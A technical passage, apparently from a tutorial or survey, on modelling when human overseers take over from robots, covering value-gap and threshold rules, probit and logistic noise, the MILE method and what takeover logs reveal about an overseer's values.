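$$J(\pi_b) \ge J(\pi_t) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

At each step the teacher lets pass, the loss is at most ε by the teacher's own estimate, so the discounted sum of these losses is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10 when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The theorem limits how far the shared return can fall below the teacher's, but not how far it can rise above it. The bound for the action rule limits both, but it contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at this γ, compared with 100 for 1/(1 − γ).

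### Seeing a mistake and correcting it

Applying a value gap takes two abilities, since the overseer has to choose an action of their own and judge how it compares with the agent's. Luo and colleagues model these abilities separately. Their simulated overseer acts with one policy, π_exp, but judges with a value function Q_ref that comes from another, possibly much better, policy. With π for the agent's policy, the condition for a takeover is

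$$Q_{ref}(s,\pi_{exp}(s)) > Q_{ref}(s,\pi(s)) + \delta$$

They argue that people often find a mistake easier to detect than to correct well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has recognised the danger, but hard braking is a poor example to train the car on.

Luo and colleagues varied the two abilities independently on a simulated two-legged walker. The table gives the trained agent's score, where 100 is a reference expert's score. The column headings refer to the skill of the policy whose data trained the judge.

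| Overseer's own skill | Weak judge (10%) | Middling judge (60%) | Strong judge (110%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| Middling | 39 | 71 | 100 |
| Weak | 34 | 67 | 103 |

The overseer's skill hardly mattered when their judgment was strong. Weak judgment lowered the score by 30 points for a skilled overseer and by 69 for a less skilled one. Some of these averages are uncertain. The score of 79, for example, has a spread of 50 points either way. The method also relies more on the overseer's judgment than on their skill, because it trains the agent to avoid takeovers rather than to copy the corrections.

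The two abilities can also fail separately. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) bounds a supervised car's probability of failure with one error rate for the human's unsafe actions and another for the car's unsafe actions that the human fails to stop. A third term covers the human's tolerance.

People's corrections are often poor. When Teegavarapu and colleagues scored their eight participants' corrections with values from a fully trained policy, the person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. The corrections implied an average of 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for human demonstrations. In 30.1% of corrections, the robot ended up further from the goal. These values favour the trained policy's way of doing the task, so a person who grasped an object from the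 other side could score badly and still succeed. Poor corrections make it risky to treat a takeover as evidence that the overseer's action was better, though they do not prove that the judgments behind them were good.

An overseer's limited skill also changes what can be inferred from a step they don't interrupt. Suppose an overseer who is unsteady with the joystick could manage only an action worth 4 in the wide stretch. When the robot drifts, at a value of 3, the gap is 1, so they let it continue even though they know drifting is bad. A learner that assumed the overseer could always produce the best action, worth 10, would infer that drifting was worth at least 9. Under the absolute rule, the same overseer would take over, because the comparison doesn't depend on their skill.

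### Which rule fits which supervision

The right comparison depends on what happens after the overseer steps in. If they press an emergency stop, the alternative to the agent's action is ending the run. Suppose a stop is worth about the same everywhere, say 5. Then the overseer should stop the robot whenever its action is worth less than 5, which is the absolute rule with B = 5. Rejecting every action in the narrow stretch then makes sense, because stopping is better than any way of driving through it.

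The value gap fits better if the overseer has to keep driving after taking over. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a value gap to decide when an automatic guard hands control to a backup policy. In the terms used here, the value of an action is minus the estimated risk of ending up in an unsafe state. They assume only that the backup policy is safe from the starting state, so in some later states it may be no safer than the agent. If the agent's action carries a 32% risk and the backup's a 30% risk, a 10% limit on absolute risk would trigger a takeover that lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points, whereas a gap rule with a tolerance of 5 percentage points would leave the agent in control.

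Needless takeovers also limit what the agent can learn. Wagener and colleagues give an upper bound on how much less reward their agent earns than any given comparison policy. The bound's main term is proportional to the probability that the guard would have interrupted that policy. If every route to the goal runs through the narrow stretch, an overseer with B = 5 interrupts even the best policy on every run.

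The gap rule also has a weakness in safety work, because an agent can reach a dangerous state through a series of steps that each give up less than δ in value. Once it is there, the gap may be small because no action helps much. An overseer who considered the value itself as well as the gap would object earlier.

Action differences suit supervision in which the overseer wants something done in a particular way, especially if a single number can describe that preference. The drivers studied by Schwager and colleagues could override the car with the pedals or by changing its set speed. When a driver does so to go a little faster rather than to avoid danger, the difference between the car's speed and their preferred speed may be a good proxy for their dissatisfaction. Drivers still intervened after the system had adjusted to them twice, so it did not quickly satisfy even this simple preference.

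Comparing actions is less useful when the overseer doesn't know the agent's goal. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), the overseer is a program and the agent is a human pilot whose goal the program doesn't know. Their actions may differ only because the pilot is heading somewhere else. The program therefore compares the expected values of the two actions with the goal left out, so it can still step in to prevent a collision.

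A learner often has to guess which rule its overseer follows, and recordings of people give it little guidance. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the value of the current action relative to that of the best action and found that it hardly distinguished takeovers from other moments, which counts against a simple ratio rule. But they again took the values from a trained policy rather than from the participants.

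If the overseer uses the absolute rule but the learner assumes a gap, the learner will infer from each takeover in the narrow stretch that a much better action was available. The robot may then stop steering to the centre, even though that was already its best option. If the overseer uses a gap but the learner assumes the absolute rule, the learner will infer that the robot's actions in the narrow stretch are worth at least 5 whenever the overseer doesn't take over, so the robot will have no reason to prefer a wider route.

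EIL can partly avoid this problem because its score does not have to be a true value. With B = 0, a score equal to δ minus the value gap satisfies the inequalities for an overseer who follows the gap rule. The robot may then behave well, but a designer who reads the scores as values would wrongly conclude that the narrow stretch is as good a place to be as the wide one.

Some overseers react only to particular dangers. In one experiment by Pronovost and colleagues, a simulated overseer stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid takeovers learned to stay away from the ground. In this experiment, the absence of a takeover meant only that the lander was not descending dangerously. An overseer that took control whenever the value gap exceeded a small enough tolerance would also have stopped a lander that wasted time in the air.

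## Noisy thresholds: the probability of a takeover

A noisy rule gives each action a probability of a takeover. Unlike the deterministic rule, it can therefore describe an overseer who lets a robot hold straight on Monday and takes over for the same action on Tuesday.

### From a step to a curve

Suppose the overseer judges each action with an error ε, so that an action worth Q(s,a) looks as if it were worth Q(s,a) + ε. The error changes from one judgment to the next and follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The overseer applies the old rule to the value as judged, and so takes over when

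$$Q(s,a)+\varepsilon<B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}<\frac{B-Q(s,a)}{\sigma}$$

The quantity ε/σ follows the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(x) stands for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{B-Q(s,a)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Statisticians call this a probit model. Φ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals 0.16 at x = −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.84 at 1. The fraction in brackets is how far the action falls short of the threshold, in standard deviations of the overseer's error.

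With B = 5, the three actions in the wide stretch of the corridor have these takeover probabilities:

| Robot's action | Value | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to the centre | 10 | below 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.40 |
| Hold straight | 8 | below 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Drift to the wall | 3 | above 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

As σ shrinks towards 0, the fraction goes to minus infinity for actions worth more than B and to plus infinity for actions worth less. The takeover probabilities therefore go to 0 and 1 respectively, which restores the deterministic step. Only an action worth exactly B keeps a probability of one half. When σ is very large, the probability is close to one half for every action.

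The threshold could also be noisy. If the overseer's tolerance is B + η, where η is a second, independent normal error, they take over when ε − η < B − Q(s,a). The difference ε − η is also normal, with variance equal to the sum of the two variances. An overseer whose judgments have a standard deviation of 1.2 and whose tolerance has one of 1.6 is therefore as likely to take over at a given step as one with a fixed tolerance and σ = 2, because 1.2² + 1.6² = 2². This means we cannot tell from single steps whether the noise is in the overseer's judgments or their tolerance. We might be able to tell from longer records if the tolerance changes from day to day and the errors in judgment from second to second, because takeovers would then cluster on the days when the overseer is stricter.

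The formula applies to one judgment, but a run contains many. If the overseer made a judgment at each of 60 steps, with independent errors, a robot that always held straight would avoid a takeover less than 2% of the time. Even a robot that steered to the centre at every step would have a 31% chance of at least one takeover. Real errors probably last longer than a step, since someone who misjudges the distance to the wall now will also misjudge it a tenth of a second later. A value of σ that fits one step length therefore may not fit another.

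Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use the same form for a person who chooses between two options and judges each with a separate error. They interpret σ as a limit on how well the person can tell the options apart. The choice is close to a coin toss when the options' values differ by much less than σ, and practically certain when they differ by much more. An overseer who follows the value-gap rule compares the agent's action with their own in this way, and takes over with probability Φ((gap − δ)/σ). With δ = 1 and σ = 2, this probability is 0.69 for holding straight in the wide stretch, where the gap is 2, and 0.999 for drifting, where the gap is 7.

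### Logistic and two-level rules

Many models use a slightly different curve. Suppose the overseer chooses between taking over, which is worth B to them, and letting the agent continue, which is worth Q(s,a). They choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a noise parameter τ. Then

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a)=\frac{e^{B/\tau}}{e^{B/\tau}+e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{(Q(s,a)-B)/\tau}}$$

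This is the logistic function. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses it to model a human who can switch off a robot that has proposed an action. Switching off is worth 0, so B = 0. When τ is 0, the human stops exactly the harmful actions, and as τ grows, the stops become random. The paper's example of a very noisy overseer is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. If the toddler pressed a red button, the car would learn almost nothing about how well it was driving.

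Luo and colleagues use a cruder rule for their simulated overseer. It takes over with probability β when the value gap exceeds the tolerance and with probability 1 − β otherwise, with β around 0.95. Here are the three rules side by side, with the two-level rule applied to the absolute threshold B = 5 for the sake of comparison:

| Action value | Probit (σ = 2) | Logistic (τ = 1.2) | Two-level (β = 0.95) |
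|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0000003 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 5.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 4.9 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Near the threshold, the probit and logistic curves are almost the same, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. Both describe an overseer who sometimes gets close calls wrong. The two-level rule describes an overseer who always knows which side of the threshold the agent is on but sometimes lapses, and is as likely to lapse when the agent does very well as when it barely passes.

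The difference matters for accidents. If an elbow knocks the joystick while the robot is doing something worth 15, the resulting takeover has a probability of about one in 4,000 under the logistic rule and about one in 3.5 million under the probit rule. A learner that fits a probit curve therefore has to distort its value estimates a good deal to explain the accident. A modeller can avoid this by adding a small, constant chance of a lapse to the curve.

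The two-level rule also uses a single number to set the probabilities of false alarms and missed takeovers, although a person may be prone to one and not the other. Teegavarapu and colleagues give each its own probability and set both from the rates in human data, though their threshold applies to recent progress rather than the current action. Luo and colleagues accept that their own rule may not fully represent real people. They use it to test a learning method, and it has no parameters for what the overseer expects or how much effort a takeover requires.

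### MILE: what the overseer expects the robot to do

MILE (model-based intervention learning), by Korkmaz and Bıyık, includes both. A person overseeing a moving robot arm usually can't inspect each action before it happens, so they have to decide whether to take control based on what they expect. MILE therefore compares the action the overseer would take with the action they think the robot is about to take.

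The overseer's own action comes from a Boltzmann model, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

For the values 10, 8 and 3, this gives probabilities of 0.88 for steering to the centre, 0.12 for holding straight and about 0.001 for drifting, so the overseer usually, but not always, chooses the highest-valued action.

The *mental model*, written π̂, is a second probability distribution. It describes what the overseer believes the robot will do in this state. If the overseer has action *a* in mind, the probability that they take over is

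$$P(\text{takeover}\mid a,s)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

The middle term is the average value of the robot's action according to the mental model, and *c* is the cost of taking over. If grabbing the controls is hard work, *c* is high and the overseer steps in only for a large expected gain. This cost has the same place in the formula as the tolerance δ, and we cannot tell a high cost from a small difference in value by observing takeovers alone. The overall probability of a takeover is the average of this expression over the actions the overseer might have in mind, weighted by π_h.

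Suppose c = 2 and σ = 2, and the overseer distrusts the robot. They expect it to drift half the time, hold straight 30% of the time and steer to the centre 20% of the time. The expected value of its action is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.9.

- If the overseer has steering to the centre in mind, the fraction is (10 − 5.9 − 2)/2 = 1.05, and they take over with probability 0.85.
- If they have holding straight in mind, the fraction is 0.05 and the probability is 0.52.
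- If they have drifting in mind, the probability is below 0.01.

The weighted average is 0.81. If the overseer instead trusts the robot and expects it to steer to the centre 80% of the time and hold straight otherwise, the expected value rises to 9.6 and the probability of a takeover falls to 0.19. The state is the same in both cases, and the robot may be about to drift in both, so a trusting overseer's inaction is weaker evidence that they liked what the robot actually did. Raising *c* from 2 to 6 similarly lowers the distrustful overseer's probability of taking over from 0.81 to 0.15.

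### From values to policies

A robot that learns from takeovers doesn't know Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık remove it from the formula with a property of the Boltzmann model. The logarithm of π_h(a|s) is Q(s,a) minus a term that is the same for every action, so that term cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from another:

$$\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

In the corridor, ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, the difference between 10 and 8. Substituting log-probabilities for values gives

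$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s)]-c}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

The formula now contains only two policies, and MILE represents each with a neural network. The robot's own policy takes the place of π_h, so training pushes the robot towards behaving as the overseer would. The second network is the mental model, which MILE discards after training. The formula is differentiable, so the takeovers can train both networks at once.

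For continuous actions, such as arm movements, MILE sums two equally weighted losses. The *intervention loss* compares the predicted probability of a takeover with whether one happened at each step, and it trains both networks. If the predicted probability is 0.81, the loss is −ln 0.81 = 0.21 when the overseer takes over and −ln 0.19 = 1.66 when they don't. The *policy loss* is the negative log-probability that the robot's policy assigns to the overseer's corrective actions, and it trains only the policy. For discrete actions, MILE uses a single loss that treats "no takeover" as another option alongside the actions the overseer could choose.

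Uninterrupted steps thus shape the policy without our having to assume that the overseer would have picked the robot's action. However, the intervention loss for continuous actions depends only on the state and the two networks, not on the robot's actual action. Training can fit an unexpected takeover by changing either the robot's policy or the second network, which represents what the overseer supposedly expected, and the loss doesn't tie that second network to how the robot behaves.

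Korkmaz and Bıyık also make the simplifying assumption that an overseer who has taken over acts according to π_h. But in their model a takeover is more likely when the overseer has a good action in mind, so corrections should be better on average than actions drawn from π_h. For the distrustful overseer above, steering to the centre should make up 92% of corrections instead of 88%. The difference is small here, but it grows with *c*.

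A bigger practical difficulty is that the scale of log-probabilities varies widely between tasks and networks, so Korkmaz and Bıyık set *c* and σ by hand for each task. The last column of this table applies their formula to an overseer who expects the robot's action to be worth exactly as much as their own.

| Task | c | σ | Takeover probability with nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 3 | 1 | 0.001 |
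| Opening a drawer | 60 | 75 | 0.21 |
| Pressing a button | 150 | 200 | 0.23 |
| Inserting a peg (real robot) | 70 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Inserting a peg (simulated) | 75 | 175 | 0.33 |

The costs are in different units, so a cost of 150 doesn't mean that it was fifty times harder to take over from the button-pressing robot than from the lander. In the four tasks with an arm, the model puts the overseer in control on a fifth to a third of steps even when a takeover would gain them nothing. This is hard to believe of someone weighing costs against benefits. The settings may still predict well, since they bring the model's takeover rate close to the rates in the data.

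### How well MILE works

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE in simulation on the lunar lander and three arm tasks. An expert policy played the overseer and used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in. They tuned *c* to keep takeovers below 30%. After one round of training, with 15 episodes in each arm task and 5 in the lander, MILE had the best or joint-best result in all four tasks. HG-DAgger and two methods that imitate both robot and overseer with different weights (IWR and Sirius) matched it on the lander, and RLIF matched it on the simulated peg task.

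They then trained over 20 rounds of one episode each on the drawer and the peg. Within ten rounds, MILE matched the success rate of the expert that supervised it, and it later surpassed that rate, while most of the other methods did not reach it. As in the EIL simulations, the overseer fitted the method's model by construction.

In the real-world task, a robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through the matching hole of a wooden box, with very little margin. Its initial policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. A person then supervised the arm with a game controller for six rounds of three runs each. MILE succeeded in 80% of attempts after four rounds, or twelve runs, while the other imitation methods barely improved. The comparison did not include RLIF.

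A study with ten participants, aged 20 to 28, tested how well the model predicts real takeovers on the same task. Each participant first watched three runs of the initial policy to get some idea of what to expect from the robot, and MILE's mental model started from the same three runs. In one part of the study, the participants supervised five runs, and in another, five rounds of two runs with retraining after each round.

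MILE predicted their takeovers better than two baselines did. One always predicted no takeover, which would have been right 60–70% of the time, since people intervened at a rate of 30–40%. The other was a neural network trained to classify takeovers on data from earlier rounds. Both are easy to beat, because the first ignores the robot and the second had only a handful of runs to learn from. The result suggests that a model with built-in structure makes better use of scarce data, but it doesn't show which part of the structure helps. Comparing MILE with a plain value-gap rule, or with a version of itself without the mental model, would have been more informative.

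A larger test was less favourable. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) adapted MILE to 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The adapted version learns two value functions instead of two policies, and learns *c* from the data instead of using a hand-set value. Wang compared it with a method that learns two value functions without ever computing a takeover probability. One function falls from step to step as the correction approaches, and the other ranks the corrected motion above the motion the robot had planned.

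The second method was significantly better at inferring where the person wanted the object to go and at forecasting when they would step in. The adapted MILE also got worse at inferring the goal for people whose corrections it had not trained on. This isn't a direct test of the noisy rule, because Wang's forecasts came from another network that took the history of learned values as input, not from the predicted takeover probabilities. The training data also contained only runs that ended in a correction, and none that the person fully accepted. Still, the result fits a limitation that Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge. MILE predicts each takeover from the current state, but people may watch a problem develop for a while before they act.

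### Contradictory labels, and when an exact rule is enough

Suppose an overseer has let an action pass nine times and taken over once. Benavoli and colleagues show how a learner would score possible explanations of such data. Under an exact rule, the probability of the data is a product of ones and zeros. Every possible value of the action contradicts at least one of the ten decisions, so the product is always zero. Under the probit rule, the factors lie between 0 and 1, so some values explain the data better than others.

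The value that best explains nine passes and one takeover is the one at which the overseer takes over 10% of the time. Since Φ(−1.28) = 0.10, that value is B + 1.28σ, or about 7.6 in the corridor. For an action with six passes and four takeovers, the estimate falls to about 5.5. EIL's hinge losses gave both actions the same score. The two-level rule doesn't separate their values either, since it only determines which side of the threshold an action is on, but it does give the odds that each action is acceptable. With β = 0.95 and both sides equally likely at the outset, those odds are 361 to 1 in the six-to-four case and about 17 billion to 1 in the nine-to-one case.

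This flexibility has drawbacks. If the overseer lets an action pass ten times out of ten, the probit estimate of its value is infinite, so the learner needs another assumption to keep it finite. A noisy rule can also hide errors that aren't noise. If the overseer became stricter partway through the data, an exact rule produces a contradiction, which at least alerts the designer that something has changed. A probit rule with a fixed threshold gives an estimate near B, which wrongly implies that the overseer was undecided all along.

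The exact rule is good enough when few actions are near the threshold. With errors of σ = 0.5, an overseer would misjudge fewer than one in a thousand actions that are at least 2 points from the threshold. Overseers who veto only obvious catastrophes, in a game slowed down for them, may come close to this.

The exact rule can also suffice for a noisy overseer if the agent only needs to stay on the right side of the threshold. Luo and colleagues prove this for the two-level rule with any β above 0.5. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step without a takeover and 0 for each step with one. An action past the threshold then earns 1 − β on average and any other action earns β, so the best policy is one that never crosses the threshold, if such a policy exists. The noise slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best. With β = 0.6, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.05 and 0.95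 when β = 0.95, and the agent needs about a hundred times as many steps to tell the two kinds of action apart with the same confidence. In simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, an agent coped with high rates of both false and missed emergency stops, although its training method also kept it close to its initial policy.

An agent that has to choose among acceptable actions needs the probit curve. In the wide stretch, holding straight and steering to the centre are both above the threshold, so the exact rule and the two-level rule give them the same probability of a takeover. With σ = 2, the probit rule predicts about 67 takeovers per thousand judgments for holding straight and about 6 for steering to the centre.

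## What takeovers and uninterrupted steps reveal about values

The noisy rule gives the probability of a takeover from an action's value. A learner has to do the reverse and infer the overseer's values from a log of takeovers and uninterrupted steps. A quantity is *identifiable* if a learner could recover it from unlimited data of a given kind. How much of an overseer's values is identifiable depends largely on the overseer's errors, and an overseer who never errs reveals less than one who sometimes does.

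### An exact rule reveals a boundary

Suppose the overseer takes over exactly when Q(s,a) < B, and the learner has seen how the overseer responds to every action in every state. The learner then knows exactly which actions are in the good-enough region, but not how far any action's value is from the threshold. Applying the same order-preserving function to the values and to B leaves every takeover decision unchanged. For example, cubing changes the corridor's values from 10, 8 and 3 to 1,000, 512 and 27 and the threshold from 5 to 125, and the overseer still takes over only when the robot drifts.

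The learner can't even tell how the overseer ranks actions on the same side of the threshold. An overseer who valued holding straight at 10 and steering to the centre at 8 would leave the same log as one with those values reversed, because both actions pass the threshold either way. Corrections reveal a little of the ranking. When the overseer takes over from a drifting robot and steers to the centre, the learner can infer that they preferred that to their other options, though not by how much.

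A boundary is more informative if the value is a simple function of measurable features. Suppose the value is a weighted sum of the robot's distance from the wall and its speed. The overseer starts to take over at 30 cm when the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, and at 60 cm when it moves at 1 metre per second. Both points lie on the threshold, so they have the same value, and an extra 0.5 metres per second must lower the value as much as losing 30 cm of clearance does. These two points determine the ratio of the weights but not their size.

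### Noise of a known shape reveals spacing

With probit noise, the takeover rate changes smoothly with the value, so a learner who knows the shape of the curve can read it backwards. If *p* is the takeover rate for an action, then

$$\frac{Q(s,a)-B}{\sigma}=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Let σ be the standard deviation of the overseer's error. Takeover rates of 0.6%, 6.7% and 84% imply that the three actions' values lie 2.5σ above the threshold B, 1.5σ above it and 1σ below it. If B = 5 and σ = 2, the values are the familiar 10, 8 and 3. If B = 50 and σ = 20, they are 100, 80 and 30, which fit the log equally well.

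The values are therefore identifiable up to a shift and a scale. A learner can work out that the difference in value between drifting and holding straight is 2.5 times the difference between holding straight and steering to the centre. However, it can't distinguish an overseer who cares a great deal but judges carelessly from one who cares less and judges more precisely.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for people who compare two stretches of behaviour. Error-free comparisons reveal only which stretch is better, but comparisons with Boltzmann noise also reveal by how much, because people make more mistakes when the two are close in value. Skalse and colleagues caution that recovering the size of the difference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited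 data.

Both conditions matter for takeovers, especially far from the threshold. With B = 5 and σ = 2, the waiting times grow very quickly:

| Action value | Takeover rate | Judgments needed to expect ten takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 20 |
| 8 | 1 in 15 | 150 |
| 10 | 1 in 160 | 1,600 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,300 | 43,000 |
| 15 | 1 in 3.5 million | 35 million |

An overseer would have to watch for a very long time before a learner could distinguish an action worth 12 from one worth 15. The choice of curve also matters most in this range. A takeover rate of 1 in 4,300 implies a value of 12 under the probit rule, but about 15 under the logistic rule with τ = 1.2. If the overseer also knocks the joystick by accident once in a thousand steps, those accidents will outnumber the deliberate takeovers for both actions. A learner can therefore use the log to estimate values near B fairly well,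 but can estimate the values of the best actions only very poorly.

### When the shape of the noise is unknown

Econometricians have studied the same problem in people's yes-or-no choices, such as whether to buy something. Charles Manski's *maximum score* method, from 1975, doesn't require the analyst to know the shape of the noise. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) describes the underlying model, in which a person says yes when a weighted sum of observed features plus an unobserved noise term is at least zero. In every situation, the noise term is equally likely to fall on either side of zero.

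If the overseer is as likely to overrate an action as to underrate it, they are more likely than not to take over exactly when the action's value is below B. The method looks for the weights that put as many decisions as possible on the right side of the threshold, which is the same as choosing the score that violates the fewest of EIL's good-or-bad inequalities.

The advantage of maximum score is that it allows the noise to differ from place to place. Suppose the corridor has a dim stretch where the overseer's error has a standard deviation of 4. When the robot holds straight there, an action with a value of 8, the overseer now takes over on 23% of steps. A learner that assumes σ = 2 everywhere would estimate the value as 6.5. Maximum score would still place the action above the threshold, since 23% is less than half.

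According to *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013), maximum score estimation identifies the weights only up to scale, and can determine only whether the probability of a choice is above or below one half. It also needs more data than a correctly specified model, such as a probit. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, while the probit's shrinks with the square root, according to *Distributed Estimation and Inference for Semi-parametric Binary Response Models* (2022). Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data with maximum score, and about 100 times as much with the probit.

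Part of the difficulty is that the number of correct decisions jumps as the weights change, which is also why EIL uses hinge losses. In *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out when a smooth substitute for this count recovers the right weights at the faster, square-root rate. They describe the conditions as nontrivial. The hinge loss doesn't meet them because the substitute must be strictly curved and the hinge has straight sides.

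Maximum score fails badly if the overseer often looks away. Someone who watches half the time can't take over on more than half of the steps, however bad the robot's actions are, so the method would classify every action as acceptable. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) discusses a later version by Manski that can use a dividing line other than one half. The right line for this overseer would be 25%, but a learner would have to know how often they watch to choose it.

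### One step as evidence

A learner rarely has enough data to estimate a rate for each action, but it can still learn from a single decision by the overseer. Suppose it is given B = 5 and σ = 2 and must determine whether holding straight is worth 8 or 4 to the overseer. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its odds before the step by the ratio of the probabilities of the overseer's decision under the two values.

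| What happened | Probability if worth 8 | Probability if worth 4 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.067 | 0.691 | about 10 to 1 for 4 |
| Uninterrupted step | 0.933 | 0.309 | about 3 to 1 for 8 |

If the learner initially considered values of 4 and 8 equally likely, a takeover would raise the probability of 4 to 91%, and an uninterrupted step would raise the probability of 8 to 75%. A takeover is stronger evidence because the overseer would rarely take over if the action were worth 8, but would let a mildly disliked action worth 4 pass nearly a third of the time.

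If the overseer watches the robot on only half of the steps, chosen at random, the probabilities of a takeover fall to 0.033 and 0.346. Their ratio is still 10 to 1, because a takeover can happen only while the overseer is watching. The probabilities of an uninterrupted step rise to 0.967 and 0.654, and their ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5.

The difference adds up over a run. Nine uninterrupted steps and one takeover favour 8 by about 2,000 to 1 if the overseer is attentive, but by only about 3 to 1 if the overseer watches half the time. The evidence is weaker still if the overseer either watches a whole run or ignores it. Half the time, the overseer then ignores the run and won't take over whatever the robot does, so a run without a takeover can't favour 8 by more than 2 to 1, however long it lasts.

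### Which options did the overseer choose between?

The same calculation works for many kinds of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice that approximately maximizes reward, with Boltzmann noise. To interpret the feedback, a designer specifies the options the person had and a *grounding*, which translates each option into something the robot does.

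A person who can switch a robot off can either press the button or do nothing. Jeon and colleagues treat pressing the button as choosing the robot's motion so far followed by standing still until the end of the task, and doing nothing as choosing the motion the robot had planned. With only two options, the choice follows the logistic takeover rule, with the value of standing still as the threshold.

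If the value of standing still varies from place to place, so does the threshold B. A robot that stops in a wide corridor may be harmless, but one that stops in a doorway blocks everyone else. An overseer who thinks so will tolerate worse driving in the doorway before stopping the robot. A learner that assumes B is constant will wrongly infer that the overseer approves of that driving.

A person may also have several ways to intervene. Someone who presses the stop button could have steered instead, so Jeon and colleagues propose treating the choice of feedback type as evidence too. If a small nudge would have fixed the problem, pressing the button suggests that the overseer saw no nudge worth making or didn't trust the robot to continue well afterwards.

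Nobody observes the overseer's set of options, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who gets that set wrong may infer the wrong reward. For example, while an overseer is reading a message, the model would count every step as a choice to let the robot continue, even though the overseer isn't choosing between that and stopping it.

### Different overseers, same log

Inattention is one of several things that can look like a difference in values. The effort of taking over is another. Suppose one overseer has a threshold of 5 but tolerates actions worth as little as 3 because the controls are awkward. Another has a threshold of 3 and finds the controls effortless. Both take over when they judge the value to be below 3, so their logs are the same and a learner would make the same estimate for both. With better controls, the two would behave differently, because only the first would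 become stricter.

An experiment that varies the effort of taking over could separate overseers who let a step pass because they find it acceptable from those who dislike it but find it too much trouble to stop. The designer could place the stop button within reach on some runs and across the room on others, and measure how far the threshold moves. Ratings after the run would also help, since the second kind of overseer would complain about many of the steps they let pass.

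Charging the overseer a fee of known value for each takeover would also determine the scale. Suppose the fee is worth 2 points of value. If it lowers the takeover rate for holding straight from 6.7% to 0.6%, the action has moved from 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the threshold. The 2 points therefore equal one standard deviation, so σ is 2.

Expectations are harder to separate from values. An overseer may let a robot drift because they don't mind it being near the wall, or because they expect it to turn back. MILE learns both from the same takeovers, which can't distinguish them, so the designer needs separate evidence of what the overseer expects. The designer could pause the robot before some steps and ask the overseer what it will do next, or show a preview of the planned motion on half of the runs. If the overseer takes over from the same drift only when the preview shows that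 it will continue, they object to the collision it would cause, not to the drift itself.

It also helps to test people on a task where everyone knows what counts as success. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes research that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves. The researchers could assume that a server wants to win the game, so they could infer beliefs from the remaining differences in behaviour. Similarly, in a video game with a public score, an overseer's takeovers could reveal what they expect from the agent.

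Inattention can make an unacceptable action look acceptable. For example, an overseer who watches half the time takes over from an action worth 4 on 35% of steps. A learner that assumes constant attention would estimate the action's value at 5.8, above the threshold for an acceptable action. The designer could check for inattention by planting obvious errors in a simulator. An attentive overseer would catch nearly all of them, so one who catches half is probably watching half the time. An eye tracker would provide more detail, but a person can look at a robot while thinking about something else. An overseer who reacts slowly can also appear tolerant because they take over late.

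### From values to rewards

An action value combines what the overseer wants with what they expect to happen. A robot that moves to a new building or gets better brakes needs to separate the two, because approaching a wall at a given speed may no longer be dangerous. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the underlying rewards from behaviour, and some of its known ambiguities also apply to takeovers.

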